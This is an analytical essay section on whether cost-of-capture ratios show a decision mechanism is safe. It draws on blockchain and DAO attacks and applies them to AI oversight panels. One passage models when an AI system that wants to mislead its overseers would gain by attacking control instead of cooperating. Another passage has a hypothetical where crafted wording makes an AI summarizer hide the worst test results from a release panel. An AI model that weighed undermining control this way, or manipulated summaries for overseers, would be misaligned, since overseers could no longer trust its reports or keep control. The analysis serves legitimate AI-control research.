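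## Whether a high ratio shows that a mechanism is safe

A capture ratio above one shows that an attacker who wants money would lose it by every route that somebody has priced. To conclude that the mechanism is safe, an evaluator has to assume four more things:

1. Attackers act only for gain.
2. The evaluator knows what the cheapest route to capture costs.
3. The evaluator knows the value controlled, and that value has a limit.
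4. Capture is the failure that matters.

The assumption about cost is the weakest, because a single missed route to capture makes it false. A low ratio doesn't reliably predict capture either, since some blockchains and DAOs with very low ratios have survived for years.

### Attackers who accept a loss

In June 2025 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Fortune (2025) reported that the group destroyed the money to send a political message. The same motive could lead someone to capture a vote, although this attack was a hack. The attackers made no profit, so a test based on profit would have predicted no attack. Comparing the cost of the attack with the full $90 million would have worked better, but a group bent on harm might spend $100 million to destroy $90 million.

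Other attackers want control, as Justin Sun did at Steem, and some have motives that are hard to separate. In August 2025 the blockchain network Qubic directed its miners to Monero, a currency designed for privacy, and announced a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025) estimate in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* that Qubic mined about 23% of Monero's blocks on average. Its share sometimes exceeded half for about an hour, but never for a whole day. Qubic also withheld some new blocks and released them later, a tactic called *selfish mining* that wastes other miners' work.

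Qubic earned no more this way than it would have earned by mining honestly, but it disrupted Monero, whose users saw longer stretches of recent transaction history rewritten. Qubic said it spent part of its Monero income on buying back its own token, and the publicity may have helped that token too. Lee and Kim leave open whether Qubic had something to gain from the disruption itself. An evaluator who counted only mining rewards would have seen no point in the attack. The case is therefore better evidence that evaluators can overlook a source of gain than that attackers ignore gain.

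The test can still be applied to attackers who don't mind losing money if the evaluator treats the most they would pay as the value of capture to them. But no market supplies that figure, so the evaluator has to guess it. It is easier to estimate how much money they can raise. In the invented DAO whose votes cost $14,000 to borrow, the loan tied up $7.5 million, which a government could raise but most people with a grudge could not. For these attackers, the capital required is a better measure of protection than the cost of capture.

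### What an AI system has to lose

An AI system that tries to mislead its overseers may have no use for money, but it may still have something to lose. Under a 2026 proposal, developers would find out which of a system's unintended wishes take little to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores, and grant them as long as nobody catches the system undermining control. The cost of an attack would then be whatever the system loses if it is caught.

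In simplified form, let 1 stand for everything the system could get from a successful attack, and *s* for what it gets by cooperating. A failed attack gets it nothing. If it believes the developers will keep their promise with probability *c*, it gains by attacking only when

chance of success > *c* × *s*

With *s* at 0.9 and *c* at 95%, the system needs a more than 85.5% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If cooperation brings it only 0.2, any chance above 19% is enough. Because this threshold is a probability, overseers can compare it with how often they catch such attempts in tests.

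This works badly for a system with large ambitions. If taking control would be worth 100 on the same scale, a 0.9% chance of success is enough to make an attack worthwhile. The proposal's author concedes this, and adds that satisfying the wishes that are easy to satisfy could leave the ambitious ones driving the system's behaviour. A system might also overrate its chances, distrust the promise, or have nothing to lose because it expects its developers to replace it anyway.

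The wishes are also hard to measure. The author suggests offering a system a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, and raising the guaranteed reward until the system prefers it. In two trial conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having such wishes. The denials could be true, or the model could have learned that admitting to such wishes looks bad.

### The route nobody priced

Suppose a panel of five decides whether a company may release an AI model, and a false approval is worth $42 million to the company. The members rely on a summary of the test results, which another AI model writes. The company has three routes to an approval:

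| Route | Cost of capture | Ratio to $42 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe three members at $20 million each | $60 million | 1.4 |
| Hire three members away and get friendly people appointed in their place | $45 million | 1.1 |
| Find wording that makes the AI model leave the worst results out of its summary | $200,000 | 0.005 |

An evaluator who overlooked the summary would report a ratio of 1.1 and pass the panel. If the panel's sponsor then raised salaries until bribes cost $120 million, the true ratio would still be 0.005.

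Finding another route to capture can lower the calculated cost of capture but never raise it. For a given value controlled, the calculated ratio is therefore an upper limit on the true ratio, and a low result is more trustworthy than a high one. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of having missed a route that costs less than the value controlled, the panel has at most an 80% chance of actually passing, whether the calculated ratio is 1.1 or 1,000.

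Specialists can also miss ways to attack a mechanism. Under Budish's earlier formula, bribing Bitcoin's miners had an expected cost of roughly $26 billion, but Newman found a way to do it for an expected $310 million or so. Suppose an attacker could make $5 billion by betting on a fall in Bitcoin's price, which is about the lowest total value of open Bitcoin options in the three years before Newman wrote. Newman's attack would lower the ratio of cost to value from about 5 to 0.06 without any change to Bitcoin itself. Few attackers could back the promises that the cheaper attack requires, but an evaluator who didn't know about the attack could not have taken that into account.

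Some attackers might gain access by being appointed. Feichtinger and colleagues mention Wonderland, a DAO whose treasury manager turned out to be a convicted criminal with a hidden identity. No calculation based on the price of votes would account for this.

### Harm without a limit

If an evaluator treats the worst results of releasing an AI model as unlimited harm, every mechanism gets a ratio of zero, so a good panel scores the same as a bad one. If the evaluator leaves that harm out, the ratio is usable but covers only attackers who want something with a price.

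Deb and colleagues accept that a malicious attacker may act even at a loss, so they define a stricter standard, *strong cryptoeconomic safety*, under which no honest user loses any money. Their insurance scheme could meet this standard by reimbursing an exchange that handed over money, but it cannot compensate people who have died.

Irreversible harm also changes which probability matters. If a panel has a 1% chance of capture each year, its chance of being captured at least once in a century is 63%. An insurer that repays thefts can tolerate that because it cares about the average yearly loss. If the first capture could do permanent damage, the 63% chance matters more than the yearly average.

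The value of even an ordinary prize can grow far beyond an old estimate. According to Budish, open Bitcoin futures on two American exchanges were worth about $160 million in June 2018. By April 2024, open futures on just one of those exchanges were worth about $9 billion. If the profit from crashing Bitcoin had grown by the same factor while the cost stayed the same, a ratio of 10 would have fallen below 0.2.

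### Hard to capture and still wrong

A mechanism can have a high ratio and still make bad decisions. A fair coin tossed in a locked room is almost impossible to rig, but it gives the wrong answer to about half of all yes-or-no questions. A panel that rejects every model is equally secure against anyone seeking a false approval, but it is useless because it rejects safe models too.

Honest voters can also get a result they did not choose. Many DAO members vote through a website called Tally. From April to August 2021, a bug there recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour, and voters could not change a vote once cast. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug significantly influenced any result. But the bug could have passed a proposal that most voters opposed, even in a DAO whose tokens were far too expensive for any attacker to buy.

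An attacker may only want to stop a mechanism from deciding, which doesn't require controlling its decisions. The $11 billion estimate for corrupting Ethereum is the cost of making operators sign two conflicting ledgers. Budish calculates that someone with more than a third of all stake could halt the network by staying silent, at a cost of 0.09% of the honest operators' stake for a day or 4.68% for a week. If honest stake were $33 billion, that would be about $30 million or $1.5 billion. The attacker would still need billions in capital, but would lose little of it in a short attack. AI oversight has the same weakness if a dangerous system keeps running until a panel votes to stop it, because an attacker then only has to prevent the vote.

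### Why some cheap targets survive

Ampleforth's treasury was worth about five times its assigned votes in March 2024, and three delegates held a majority of those votes. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no case, there or elsewhere, in which a majority of voters had seized a treasury like this. Bitcoin also looks weak by one measure. Its miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years, so on Budish's figures, outmatching them long enough to erase a payment would take only about $5 million in running costs.

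Budish's explanation is that the $5 million leaves out the cost of the equipment. The chips that mine Bitcoin are useless for almost anything else, so an outsider who bought enough of them to attack the currency would lose about $12.5 billion if the attack made Bitcoin worthless. On this view, Bitcoin's ratio only seemed low because the calculation omitted this loss. Attackers did strike Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic, smaller offshoots of the two main currencies, perhaps because the equipment used to mine them kept its value for other uses. The explanation does not cover someone who bribes miners, though, because a briber owns no chips.

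Honesty may also help. Buterin suggests miners' altruism as an explanation, but notes that anyone who relies on it would have to accept much weaker designs as well. Newman doubts that miners are so principled. When F2Pool, a large mining pool, manipulated the times recorded on its blocks for extra profit, its members did not leave in large numbers.

The law probably deters more people. Newman expects organizing such an attack in the United States to count as market manipulation and carry heavy civil and criminal liability. That liability would not deter a hostile government or someone who could stay anonymous. Victims might also retaliate by renting enough computing power to restore the true record. Budish finds this argument logically sound, but it requires every large user to be ready to mount an attack immediately. It also fails against an attacker who has already profited from the fall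 in price.

The evidence that reputation deters capture is mixed. In early 2022 Sun allegedly borrowed a large number of tokens to sway a vote at MakerDAO, a lending service, and returned them without voting after people noticed. A couple of days later, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, Sun made a similar attempt at Compound, which also failed. Exposure seems to have stopped the first attempt without discouraging the second.

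Luck is difficult to rule out as the reason a DAO has survived. A DAO with a 10% chance of attack each year has a 59% chance of going five years without one, so one DAO's survival proves very little. Indexed Finance survived its first attack partly because the attacker bought too few tokens.

For Bitcoin, the lost equipment and the law together seem the most convincing explanation. For Ampleforth, luck is as plausible as any other explanation, although an attack would have been public for over four days before voting closed. Most of these protections depend on people who can go to prison or lose their reputations, such as a panel of named reviewers. AI agents can't be deterred this way unless the law can reach their owners, so a low ratio is more worrying for them.

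### Two other tests

Besides comparing the cost of capturing a mechanism with the value it controls, evaluators can attack the mechanism themselves and measure how often it decides wrongly, or count how many parties would have to collude to control it. Each of these three methods finds problems that the other two miss.

| Test | What it is best at detecting | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capture against value controlled | Bribes worth paying, and prizes that have outgrown their protection | Unpriced routes, honest mistakes, attackers who accept a loss |
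| Error rate under attack | Honest mistakes, and inputs that mislead the decision-makers | Bribes and threats that testers cannot try, and the size of the prize |
| Number of parties who must collude | One person, company or model that can decide alone, whatever its motive | The price of each party, and attackers who bring their own votes |

Testing a mechanism by attacking it doesn't require a theory of what attackers want. It would probably have exposed the AI-written summary in the panel example, if the testers had thought to include it. But a mechanism that withstands every test attack may still be unsafe. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. Someone who can try 1,000 times might still succeed several times, and a real attacker may make far more attempts than the testers did, as a model in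 training does when it produces thousands of answers for the same judge.

Counting parties is quick and works even when neither the cost nor the prize can be priced. For blockchains the usual count is the *Nakamoto coefficient*, the smallest number of addresses that together hold more than half the votes. In March 2024 it was 12 for Compound's assigned votes, but four months later a group won its disputed vote there with tokens it had gathered itself. Budish argues that counting suits a company that runs its own servers and decides who may operate them. In a network that anyone can join, the evaluator also has to consider what the necessary share would cost. A panel with fixed members is more like the company, as long as outsiders cannot influence appointments.

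A mechanism can be cheaper to capture even when capturing it requires bribing more people. In Newman's two Bitcoin examples, an attacker must bribe at least 11 miners to get a majority of the computing power if each has at most 5% of it, and at least 17 if each has at most 3%. The expected cost is almost 90% lower in the second example, partly because small miners are cheaper to bribe and partly because the example assumes fewer incorruptible miners.

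Attack testing can improve the estimate of the ratio. If testers find a reliable way to mislead a judge for $30,000, the cost of capture is at most about $30,000 plus the cost of using the method, whatever the earlier estimate was. If they spend $500,000 and find nothing, the evaluator has learned that this team, with these methods, needed more than that, but an attacker with a better idea might need much less.
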